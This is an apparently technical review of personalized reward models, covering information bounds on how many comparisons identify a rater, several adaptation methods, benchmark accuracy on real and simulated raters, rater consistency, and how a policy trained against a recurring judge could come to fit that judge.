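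### An information bound

Suppose every new rater is one of 16 equally likely types. A perfect answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of remaining types, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Each halving gives one bit of information, the amount in an answer when yes and no are equally likely, so finding the right type takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

People sometimes pick the response they would normally reject. If an answer is wrong with probability e, part of its one bit is noise. The binary entropy measures how much:

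H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) is 0 for a rater who is never wrong and 1 for a rater who answers at random (e = 0.5). Each answer carries at most 1 − H(e) bits about the rater's type, so finding the type takes at least 4 / (1 − H(e)) comparisons. For a rater who is wrong 20% of the time, H(e) is 0.72, so each answer carries at most 0.28 bits and the minimum is 15 comparisons.

| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Minimum to be almost certain of the type | Minimum to be right for 90% of raters |
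|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 15 | 12 |
| 35% | 0.07 | 61 | 48 |

The last column comes from Fano's inequality. If the method may name the wrong type for one rater in ten, the requirement falls from 4 bits to about 3.14.

Raising a rater's error rate from 20% to 35% quadruples the minimum number of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends on the gap between the two responses' scores. Gaps of about 2.9, 1.4 and 0.6 give error rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, so the same person can be reliable on one pair and close to random on another.

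### Why real questions take more

The bound assumes that every question is as informative as possible and that the method combines the noisy answers perfectly. Simpler methods can need many more answers. Four well-chosen questions would identify one of 16 types if the rater never erred. At 20% noise, a developer could ask each question nine times and take the majority answer. This takes 36 answers and finds the right type for 92% of raters, while the bound for 90% of raters is 12 answers. Real raters would also remember their earlier answers, so repeating questions would provide even less information.

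Most response pairs don't divide raters evenly. If 15 of the 16 types prefer the same response, an answer with 20% noise carries about 0.07 bits, a quarter of the maximum at that noise level. Comparisons can also overlap. Two pairs whose responses differ mainly in length test nearly the same preference.

Knowing how common each type is reduces the number of comparisons needed. If one type makes up half the population and the other 15 share the rest equally, finding a rater's type takes 2.95 bits on average, and the minimum at 20% noise falls from 15 comparisons to 11. A model can use these frequencies only if it has learned them from other raters.

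The information bound is the minimum number of labels needed to identify a rater fully. A developer may only need to predict most of the rater's choices, which can take fewer labels. Barreto and colleagues simulated 8,192 types of rater, so identifying a rater's type takes 13 bits if all types are equally likely. Ten labels provide at most 10 bits, but they were enough to predict about 70% of a new rater's choices. The model had adapted well by 30 labels, and further labels improved accuracy only slightly.

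### Labels from other raters

The shared part of a personalized reward model needs data too, and Barreto and colleagues analyze whether that data should come from more people or from more labels per person. Suppose m raters each label n comparisons. For a given model, the difference between its average loss on these labels and its expected loss over the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

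(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

V_within is how much the loss varies between comparisons for the same rater, averaged over raters. V_between is how much the average loss varies between raters. Extra labels per rater reduce only the first term inside the inner brackets. The bound levels off at a constant as n grows, but falls to zero as m grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

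The table below shows the size of the effect for V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Its first and last rows both use 10,000 labels in total.

| Raters | Labels per rater | Bound on the difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0426 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.0421 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0062 |

With 100 raters, collecting unlimited labels from each barely helps, because a person's hundredth label adds little information about people outside the sample. For a fixed labeling budget, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different rater.

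That advice is harder to follow when the model must also learn to adapt. With one label per rater, a developer can fit a rater's weights but has no second label to test their predictions. Barreto and colleagues can extend their analysis to adaptation by treating the fitting step as part of the model, but each training rater must then supply more labels for that step.

The analysis assumes that the training raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, which is rarely true of paid annotators. It also assumes that each rater's comparisons are independent draws, and it caps the loss so that one very confident mistake can't dominate. A second version of the bound, which covers the model training produces rather than one fixed in advance, includes a term for how many different models training could have produced. The general estimate of this number is extremely large for language.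 Developers can therefore use the result to guide how they allocate labels, but not to calculate how many raters to recruit.

Neither version says how many labels a new rater must provide.

### Comparisons per new rater in PAL

Chen and colleagues do analyze the new rater's labels, for a simplified version of PAL-A. Let K be the number of prototypes, D the number of values in a response embedding, m the number of training raters and n the number of comparisons from each rater, including the new one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new rater's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible PAL model by at most

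√((D² + DK²) / m) + √(K / n).

The first term is the error in what the model learned from other raters, and the second is the error in placing the new rater among the prototypes. To keep the second term fixed, the number of comparisons n must grow in proportion to the number of prototypes K. In an earlier analysis without prototypes, which Chen and colleagues cite, n must grow in proportion to D, which is usually far larger than K.

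This describes how the requirement grows and doesn't mean that K comparisons are enough. With its constant included, the second term is 3L√(K/n), where L limits how steeply the loss can change with the score gap. If K = 2 and L = 1, the term stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until the rater has made 18 comparisons, and it reaches 0.1 only after 1,800. But in the test with simulated length preferences, PAL needed only 20 comparisons from an unseen rater to match its accuracy on seen raters. It needed about 40 in a separate numerical simulation.

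The first term is just as conservative. For embeddings of 1,000 values, it becomes small only with well over a million training raters, many more than any dataset in this field contains.

The proof assumes that a linear map takes embeddings to the space in which PAL measures distance, and that the embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere. Real response pairs often come from similar language models and cluster, so a typical comparison may be less informative than the proof assumes. The result also measures the new rater's loss relative to the best PAL model. If a rater's ideal point lies outside the region that blends of the prototypes can reach, even the best model is wrong about the rater, and more comparisons won't correct this.

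### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A developer who can choose the questions needs fewer of them. PReF picks the pair whose predicted score gap could be furthest from the truth, given what the rater has answered so far. As before, Δ is the difference between two responses on the base reward functions. Let ŵ be the current estimate of the rater's weights and C the set of weights that remain plausible. The uncertainty about a pair is

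U(Δ) = max over w in C of |w · Δ − ŵ · Δ|.

This is different from choosing the pair whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. A model may predict with high confidence that a rater is indifferent between two responses, and asking the rater to compare them would then reveal little.

Checking every plausible w would take too long, so Shenfeld and colleagues use an approximation in which U(Δ) is proportional to

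√(Δᵀ J⁻¹ Δ), where J = βI + Σ p_s(1 − p_s) Δ_s Δ_sᵀ.

The sum covers the questions already asked, p_s is the predicted probability for question s at the current weights, β is the strength of the L2 penalty, and I is the identity matrix. J measures the amount of evidence about each direction in weight space, and its inverse is largest in directions that no question has tested. The factor p_s(1 − p_s) is 0.25 when the model predicts 50% and about 0.05 when it predicts 95%, so a question with an almost certain answer adds little evidence.

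In the earlier example, the rater preferred the shorter, less formal response, and it was unclear whether brevity or formality mattered. With β = 1, the uncertainty is 1.18 for another pair of the same kind and 1.30 for a pair that differs only in length, if its Δ has the same overall size. It is highest, at 1.41, for a pair in which one response is both shorter and more formal than the other. This pair is the most useful to ask about because a rater who likes brevity would pick the shorter, more formal response, while one who dislikes formality would reject it.

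PReF calculates the direction with the greatest uncertainty and has the language model generate two responses that differ along it, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in an existing dataset. In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same performance as more than 40 random ones.

Even well-chosen questions can't reveal a rater's taste for something the base functions don't measure. PReF chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the rater's weights on those functions, and it has no weight for that taste.

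### What 10 or 25 comparisons leave unknown

A method can also report its remaining uncertainty about a rater's preferences. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which takes a weighted average of the parameters of several copies of a language model, each fine-tuned for one predefined reward, such as coherence or imagery. BPM infers the weights that suit a rater from that rater's comparisons alone.

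BPM begins with a prior distribution over the reward weights w, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. The prior treats every reward alike. Each comparison then multiplies the probability of w by

sigmoid(z w · d / τ),

where d is the difference between the two responses' rewards, scaled so that its largest entry is 1 or −1, and z is 1 if the rater chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The temperature τ represents noise, and BPM estimates it along with the weights. The result is a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each set of weights is after the comparisons. Its mean gives the proportions for the merged model.

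The posterior also gives an interval for each weight. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 90% for 90% intervals. People's true weights are unknown, so Shen and colleagues tested coverage in simulation, drawing weights and temperatures from BPM's own prior. The table shows coverage and average width for intervals on w/τ, averaged over three tasks.

| Method | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Width | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Width |
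|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPM | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone, ignoring the comparisons | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |
| Maximum likelihood with resampling | 53.1% | 11.144 | 61.6% | 8.974 |

BPM's intervals have close to 90% coverage, but so do intervals that ignore the rater's answers, and those are slightly narrower. After 25 comparisons, BPM's uncertainty about each weight was on average about the same as at the start, though the comparisons can still move its estimates. The coverage shows that BPM's intervals aren't too narrow, provided its assumptions hold. When Shen and colleagues fitted a prior that was too concentrated around equal weights, coverage for w fell to between 71% and 77%.

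The number of comparisons needed depends partly on the number of weights to be learned. With L rewards, L − 1 weights are free, and n comparisons can directly test at most n independent directions in the space of those weights. The radiology summarization task has 29 rewards, so ten comparisons leave at least 18 of the 28 directions untested. PReF learns six or eight weights per rater, so it has far fewer directions to test.

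Even so, after only ten comparisons, the merged models beat an equal mix of the copies on all three tasks, according to the simulated raters. With 100 comparisons, BPM's win rates, excluding ties, were 91.7% for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Some of this gain could come from mixing proportions that are better for all raters. But when pairs of simulated raters judged each other's models, built with 500 comparisons per rater, each rater preferred its own model in all six pairs.

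BPM's prior pulls the estimated weights toward an equal mix, which limits large errors but can also understate a real preference. On radiology summaries with 100 comparisons, simulated raters preferred the maximum-likelihood model's text to BPM's in about 72% of decided cases, even though the maximum-likelihood estimates varied more between samples of comparisons.

### Adding responses that nobody has labeled

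Responses are much easier to collect than labels. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each rater's comparisons with a large pool of single responses that have no labels or rater IDs. The model predicts whether a given rater would like each response, then trains on its most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. The same response can receive different pseudo-labels for different raters.

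Ordinary reward scores don't allow such guesses, because comparisons fix only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. A model might score two responses 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both predictions can be right, yet the rejected response on the first prompt (100) scores far higher than the chosen response on the second (1). PerSPL therefore adds a penalty, ((r₁ + r₂)/2)², that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. Both pairs in the example would move toward 0.5 and −0.5.

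PerSPL then fits a rising curve for each rater that converts a response's score into the probability that the rater would have chosen it. Responses with a probability above a threshold such as 0.8 get a positive pseudo-label, those below 0.2 get a negative one, and those in between get none. PerSPL then retrains the model from scratch on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and repeats the cycle.

The model derives the pseudo-labels from the comparisons it already has, so they add no new information about the rater. At best they help the model use those comparisons better, and the gains for unseen raters were accordingly small. Across four settings on Reddit TL;DR and HelpSteer2, a dataset with simulated raters, PerSPL was 0.1 to 0.7 points more accurate than the same model trained on labels alone. Without the penalty on average scores, adding pseudo-labels reduced accuracy by 1.1 to 7.1 points.

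Unlabeled responses helped more when the labels were noisy. With 20% of the labels flipped on PersonalLLM, PerSPL raised accuracy across all raters from 81.5% to 84.7%. The gain shrank to 0.7 points when the unlabeled responses came from language models that were absent from the labeled data.

On HelpSteer2, increasing the labels from each unseen rater from 10 to 50 raised PerSPL's accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. People had scored the responses in this dataset on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and in this version almost every simulated rater's preferences depended on just one of them. Identifying that attribute takes at most 2.3 bits of information, so ten labels may already have revealed most of what there was to learn about a rater. The remaining errors probably came from the shared model, which has to predict people's scores for that attribute from the text alone.

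## Accuracy gained on real and simulated raters

If a few dozen comparisons reveal what a rater likes, a personalized reward model should predict that rater's choices better than a pooled one. The best methods do so by a wide margin on simulated raters. On real raters who were absent from training, accuracy improves by 0.7 to 2 percentage points in the two main comparisons of methods.

### Unseen raters in PRISM and Reddit TL;DR

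Cai and colleagues compared MRM with a pooled model and five other personalized methods over 20 random splits of the raters. The table gives accuracy on unseen raters, each of whom supplied 50 pairs for adaptation on TL;DR. The first row shows Skywork-Reward, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training.

| Model | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen rater | TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen rater |
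|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, first version | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompt only | 63.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
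| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The row for MRM with older embeddings is the fairer comparison. Most of the methods, including the pooled model, use embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward. The last row uses embeddings from the second version, which is more accurate than the first even without personalization, by 0.6 points on PRISM and 1.9 on TL;DR. None of the competing methods uses the newer embeddings. With the older ones, MRM is 0.7 points ahead of the pooled model on PRISM and 1.2 or 1.3 points ahead on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with newer embeddings as significantly better than the best competing method.

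Training on the dataset's own labels improves accuracy much more than knowing the rater does. On PRISM, training with the raters' names removed raises accuracy by 4.7 points, and MRM adds another 0.7 points. Extra labels from the same person don't seem to help much. In the first TL;DR setting, MRM was 68.7% accurate on seen raters, who had supplied 100 pairs each, and 69.0% accurate on unseen raters, who had supplied 50 pairs each.

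Changing the number of base reward functions also had little effect. With a single function, a rater's weight can only make predictions more or less confident, or reverse all of them, so the model is close to a pooled one. Going from one function to two improved MRM slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Cai and colleagues conclude that two functions are enough, but the result could also mean that these datasets contain few individual differences that the method can find.

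Cai and colleagues also varied the number of labels from each unseen rater. Accuracy rose steadily for every method, and MRM was the most accurate throughout. GPO and VPL did better with few labels than PAL and LoRe, and LoRe improved noticeably only with more. But rising accuracy doesn't show that adaptation beats a pooled model, because a method can start below the pooled model and only come to match it. On Community Alignment, for example, Eldagla and colleagues found that five comparisons reduced accuracy and 50 only restored it.

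Lee and colleagues gave VRF between one and nine comparisons from each unseen PRISM rater. Its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 points. A single comparison carries at most one bit of information about the rater, so this lead probably comes more from a better shared model or less overfitting to the one label than from knowledge of the person.

### The worst-predicted tenth

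Average accuracy can hide poor results for some raters, so Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the raters each model predicts worst. For the tenth of unseen PRISM raters it predicted worst, MRM was right on 37.9% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing but better than the competing methods.

MRM's low accuracy on the worst tenth of raters could be due to chance rather than a minority with opposite tastes. The worst tenth are the raters with the lowest test scores, and on a short test some raters score low by bad luck. If every rater were equally predictable, at 65%, and had ten independent test comparisons, the worst tenth would average about 37%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%. MRM's figures are 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%.

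PRISM raters have more than ten test comparisons each, but many of those share a prompt, so they aren't independent. With 25 independent comparisons, chance alone would put the worst tenth of raters at 48% accuracy, and real differences between people would have to explain the rest of the gap. The low scores are weak evidence that some raters are unusual, and they don't show that MRM systematically misjudges anyone.

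### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues tested eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and the five most prolific TL;DR raters, mostly with Llama 2 7B. The table shows accuracy on raters seen in training, with the most training data the researchers used.

| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
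| Three similar past comparisons in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Rater's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One reward model per rater | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| P-RLHF | 86% | 88% | 68% |

P-RLHF is more accurate than the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Training a separate model for each rater, the simplest kind of personalization, comes second on the two simulated datasets, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, and is far ahead of VPL on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, separate models are two points less accurate than the pooled model, even though these raters supplied far more labels than an ordinary user would.

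Dong and colleagues tested new raters only on PersonalLLM. With 30 pairs from a new rater, GPO was 83% accurate, close to the 85% of a model trained on the rater's full data. It reached 85% with 100 or 300 pairs. A pooled model was 74% accurate, and fine-tuning it on the new rater's labels lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%. There is no matching test on real people. On TL;DR, GPO was less accurate than the pooled model even for raters seen in training, which gives little reason to expect the same success with new ones.

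Personalization helps most when a rater's tastes are consistently unusual. One of the eight PersonalLLM raters agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this rater's choices, P-RLHF 57%, the rater's own model 71% and GPO 81%. P-RLHF did much worse than GPO for this rater, despite having the best average accuracy.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

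Dong and colleagues also checked whether personalization damages a reward model's general judgment. They fine-tuned an existing reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better. They report a drop in performance of up to 20%, which they call a personalization tax.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% |
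| P-SOUPS, one model per rater | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per rater | 88% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% |
| TL;DR, one model per rater | 93% | 84% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% |

The pooled model lost more than the individual models in every case, so "personalization tax" is a misleading name for these losses. They came from fine-tuning on these preferences, with or without personalization. P-SOUPS raters care about qualities such as friendliness and length, and half of them contradict the other half. Training on their pooled labels gives a model nothing consistent to learn and overwrites what it had learned about safety and reasoning. A developer who personalizes a reward model still needs to check for such losses, since individual training on P-SOUPS lowered safety performance by ten points.

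### Room for personalization

The gain on TL;DR might be small because the pooled model was already nearly as accurate as the raters' own consistency allowed. Dong and colleagues compare disagreement across datasets using the share of pairs on which any rater dissents and the share on which at least 30% of raters do.

| Dataset | Any dissent | At least 30% dissent | Rater's agreement with the majority | Consistency |
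|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% | 100% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% | 100% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% | Unknown |

A TL;DR rater agrees with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would reach that accuracy. Dong and colleagues assume that people are at most 90% consistent. Under that assumption, personalization could add at most 3 to 9 points of accuracy, and P-RLHF's gain of 4 points falls within this range.

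The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both ends of the estimate are uncertain. The TL;DR data contain no repeated comparisons, so the 90% is an assumption. Dong and colleagues base it on a survey guideline that treats a Cronbach's alpha between 0.7 and 0.9 as desirable. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to different questions in a questionnaire correlate, not how often a person repeats a choice.

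The lower end measures how often a rater agrees with a majority vote that includes their own, not how accurate a pooled model is. If five people voted at random, each would still agree with the majority 69% of the time. The pooled model was 64% accurate on TL;DR, which leaves 26 points of room for improvement by the original definition. Most of that gap comes from failing to predict the majority, and a better pooled model could close that part without information about individual raters.

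### How often people repeat their choices

There is little direct evidence on how consistently raters repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same 75 response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% for pairs where they had called one "slightly" better.

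With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points, or somewhat more because each person contributed several comparisons. The task also differs from those in PRISM and TL;DR, but even the top of the error range is well below 90%.

A repeat rate of 68% doesn't limit a reward model to 68% accuracy, though. Suppose a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, independently. They repeat themselves with probability

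p² + (1 − p)²,

while a model that always predicts the favorite is right with probability p. If p is 0.8 on every pair, the repeat rate is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, and the best possible accuracy is 80%. At the other extreme, the person might be certain about 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. The repeat rate is again 68%, but now no model can do better than 68%. The ceiling therefore lies somewhere between 68% and 80%.

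If PRISM raters were equally consistent, the pooled model's accuracy of 64.2% would be 4 to 16 points below the ceiling. MRM's gain of 0.7 points is small even compared with a 4-point gap. On TL;DR, the pooled model's 67.8% could already be at the ceiling or 12 points below it.

### Why simulated raters look easier

Lee and colleagues tested VRF on both real and simulated raters using the same language model, Qwen3-0.6B, so the two sets of results can be compared. The table shows accuracy on unseen raters and the share of the pooled model's errors that VRF removed.

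| Raters | Pooled model | VRF | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 90.5% | 95.1% | 48% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 94.6% | 96.4% | 33% |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen rater | 60.4% | 62.4% | 5% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | 4% |

VRF removes about half the errors for the most diverse simulated raters and about one in 25 errors for people in PRISM. Its accuracy on PRISM is also lower than the 64.2% that Cai and colleagues report for a pooled model using embeddings from a much larger reward model. Data preparation may differ between the two studies, but the gap suggests the choice of language model can matter more than personalization.

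Some of the contrast comes from disagreement that researchers built into the simulated data. On P-SOUPS, a pooled model can do no better than guess, because raters have opposite preferences on nearly every pair. But the amount of disagreement can't explain the whole contrast. Dong and colleagues found fewer pairs with at least 30% dissent in PersonalLLM than in TL;DR, yet P-RLHF gained more than three times as much on PersonalLLM. A PersonalLLM rater dissents because of a fixed scoring rule that also applies to the next pair, whereas a person may dissent because of a lasting preference, a misreading or a near tie.

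Consistency also makes each label more informative. A rater with a constant error rate of 20% would repeat 68% of their answers, which matches the rate in the three-day test. Each answer then carries at most 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit from a simulated rater who never errs. P-SOUPS has eight combinations of preferences, so identifying one takes 3 bits. Even with perfectly chosen questions, this requires at least three comparisons from the simulated rater and 11 from the person.

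PersonalLLM's simulated raters use fixed scores and always give the same answer, but raters played by a language model can be less consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies in such judgments, which depended on how the researchers asked the question and which model they used. The "100%" for P-SOUPS in the table above therefore applies only to its stored labels, since GPT-4 might have chosen differently if asked in another way.

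Simulated raters also have few traits, and in P-SOUPS and Attributes the response pairs differ on exactly those traits. In PRISM, two answers from different language models can differ in accuracy, length, tone and many other ways at once, and the preference label doesn't show why the rater chose one over the other.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines real people's questions with preferences that researchers control. It uses 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each by a different user. LaMP-QA lists what each user wanted the answer to cover, based on the user's own account of the question. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed this list and one designed to avoid it. The benchmark counts the first as the user's choice, although the user never saw either answer.

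Five annotators scored the answers from 1 to 5. Preferred answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the user's criteria, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The difference in general quality was smaller, with helpfulness averaging 4.89 to 4.97 for preferred answers and 4.30 to 4.55 for rejected ones. Because preferred answers were still more helpful, a reward model can pick them fairly often without any information about the user.

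The table gives accuracy in the benchmark's three subject areas. The last five models were all fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on Chatbot Arena data. Four of them use personalized methods, and the fifth is a pooled model.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
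| Skywork-Reward V2, 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Pooled model | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Ma and colleagues interpret the best score, 75.9%, as a sign that reward models struggle with personalization. But the standard test doesn't give the models the user's history to personalize with, so their scores mostly measure how far the users' criteria overlap with what makes an answer good for anyone. The personalized methods were at a further disadvantage because they normally learn from several comparisons per rater. This benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt the methods.

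The tests that use the history are more informative. When Ma and colleagues put ten of the user's past questions and explanations into the prompt, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to predict the user's criteria from the history and gave these predictions to the reward models. Accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history. Given the user's true criteria, Qwen 2.5 32B agreed with the human scores about which answer served the user better on 97.5% of the pairs, so the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants from a particular answer.

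High accuracy on such pairs doesn't guarantee better text. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the answers a small policy produced with them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations were higher than those for tests built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but with only six models, values this size could easily arise by chance.

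### Similar raters or noisy data

Two explanations fit the small gains on real people. Raters may mostly want the same things, or the data may be too sparse and noisy to reveal how they differ. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. Suppose a pooled model is wrong about a rater's true preference on 20% of pairs, and the rater accidentally picks the less preferred response 20% of the time. The model predicts

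0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the rater's choices, which is about what pooled models achieve on TL;DR. If those mistakes reflect tastes peculiar to this rater, perfect personalization would raise accuracy to 80%. If the model is wrong about everyone on those pairs, personalization would gain nothing. Noise also hides part of the benefit, since the same rater without accidental choices would show a gain of 20 points instead of 12.

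Some evidence suggests that raters are similar. Dong and colleagues found some disagreement on 49% of TL;DR pairs. Five people with identical tastes would produce the same share if they all judged every pair and each erred on one in eight. However, they would split three to two on only 12% of pairs, compared with 27% in the data. The excess could come from real differences in taste or from close pairs on which people err more often. Eldagla and colleagues provide stronger evidence that raters are similar. They found that individual weights brought no benefit on Community Alignment, even for raters with 250 or more comparisons.

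Other results suggest that the data limits the gains. An unseen PRISM rater supplies about three dialogues, often on unrelated subjects. On TL;DR, MRM gained 1.2 points with 50 labels from each unseen rater, while P-RLHF gained 4 points on people who had supplied thousands. The studies use different methods and raters, so the comparison isn't clean, but this difference is what one would expect if people differed in ways that take many labels to detect. Eldagla and colleagues' test with an artificial preference rules out only strong, simple tastes that the embeddings capture well.

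Personalization may also gain little when the candidate responses are too similar. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had personalized reward models select one of 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a user. They scored each selection from 0 to 1 by its overlap with text the user had written. For every method they trained, replacing the user's fitted parameters with someone else's changed the score by at most 0.0008. The parameters may have contained nothing personal, or the explanations may have differed little in how well they suited the user, since the language model had already seen a summary of the user when it wrote all 64.

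A more direct test would compare how often two raters agree with each other and how often each repeats their own earlier choices. Two people with the same tastes and a constant error rate of 20% would agree on 68% of pairs and repeat their own choices equally often. If their true preferences differed on 14% of pairs, they would agree on about 63% but still repeat their own choices on 68%. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take about 1,400 repeated comparisons and as many between raters, assuming they were independent, whereas the three-day study had 75.

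## From a reward model's label count to a policy's speed of adaptation

Few-shot results for reward models suggest an argument about policies, in three steps:

1. A few comparisons are enough to identify a rater's tastes.
2. A policy that trains against a recurring judge, one who scores it many times, receives thousands of such signals.
3. The policy could therefore come to fit that judge early in training, even without a description of the judge.

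The first step holds for simulated raters who differ in a few traits. The evidence is much weaker for real people who were not in the training data, because knowing the rater raised accuracy by at most two points in the main comparisons. A policy also starts without the encoder or base reward functions that few-shot methods learn from other raters, though it has learned something about how tastes vary from pretraining.

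The numbers in the second step are realistic. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, trained a policy on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which makes 320,000 scored responses. It puts the total for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, at 5.3 million. But those scores recorded whether an answer was correct, whereas a rater's comparisons record preferences. A policy usually gets one number for each response it writes, with no rater ID, and that number mixes the judge's personal tastes with everything else that makes an answer good or bad.

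Predicting a judge's choices and pleasing the judge are different skills, but the third step treats them as the same. A reward model can predict choices well without changing what any policy writes, and a policy can raise its scores with one habit, such as longer answers, while learning nothing else about the judge.

### Weights, cues and visible verdicts

A policy could come to fit a judge in three ways, and they differ in what the policy has to learn.

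The simplest way for a policy to adapt to a judge is through its weights. If one judge supplies most of the reward, training makes the policy more likely to produce responses the judge likes. The policy doesn't have to recognize the judge, because there are hardly any others to distinguish that judge from. The change stays in the weights and affects every later user, including people with the opposite taste.

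With several judges, a policy could instead respond to cues about who will score the answer, such as a grading instruction or a user's way of writing. It would then have to learn what each judge likes and which cues indicate which judge. Data can contain such cues even without rater IDs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will add a "love" reaction to a response. Each training example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 or 0 for the reaction. The model pools all users into one reward, but ten turns of conversation can reveal a good deal about the person.

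The third way is to show the policy verdicts, either in its prompt or in a memory of earlier conversations. The policy can then adjust its next answer without any change to its weights, but the adjustment lasts only while it can see the verdicts. FSPO trains a policy to do this, and language models can do it to some extent without special training.

### Where training against a judge would end

For changes to the weights, a standard formula gives the end point of training. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy it started from. The policy that maximizes this objective is

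π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses, training therefore multiplies the original odds by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose two judges score the same number of responses. One gives +1 to responses with some feature, such as a joke, and the other gives them −1. Both give 0 to responses without it. The reference policy is equally likely to write a response with or without the feature, and β is 0.5. If the policy's input doesn't identify the judge, the feature's average reward is 0, and the policy remains equally likely to write either kind of response.

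Suppose the prompt now includes a cue that identifies the judge correctly 90% of the time. When the cue points to the first judge, the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the odds become e^(0.8/0.5) = e^1.6. The table also shows what happens if the first judge scores most or all of the responses.

| Who is judging | Expected reward for the feature | Odds of including it |
|---|---|---|
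| Either judge, no cue | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| First judge 75% of the time, no cue | 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Either judge, cue points to the first | 0.8 | 5 to 1 |
| First judge only | 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

When the cue points to the second judge, the odds are 1 to 5. Across all prompts, half the responses still contain the feature, so a developer who checks only the average would see no change.

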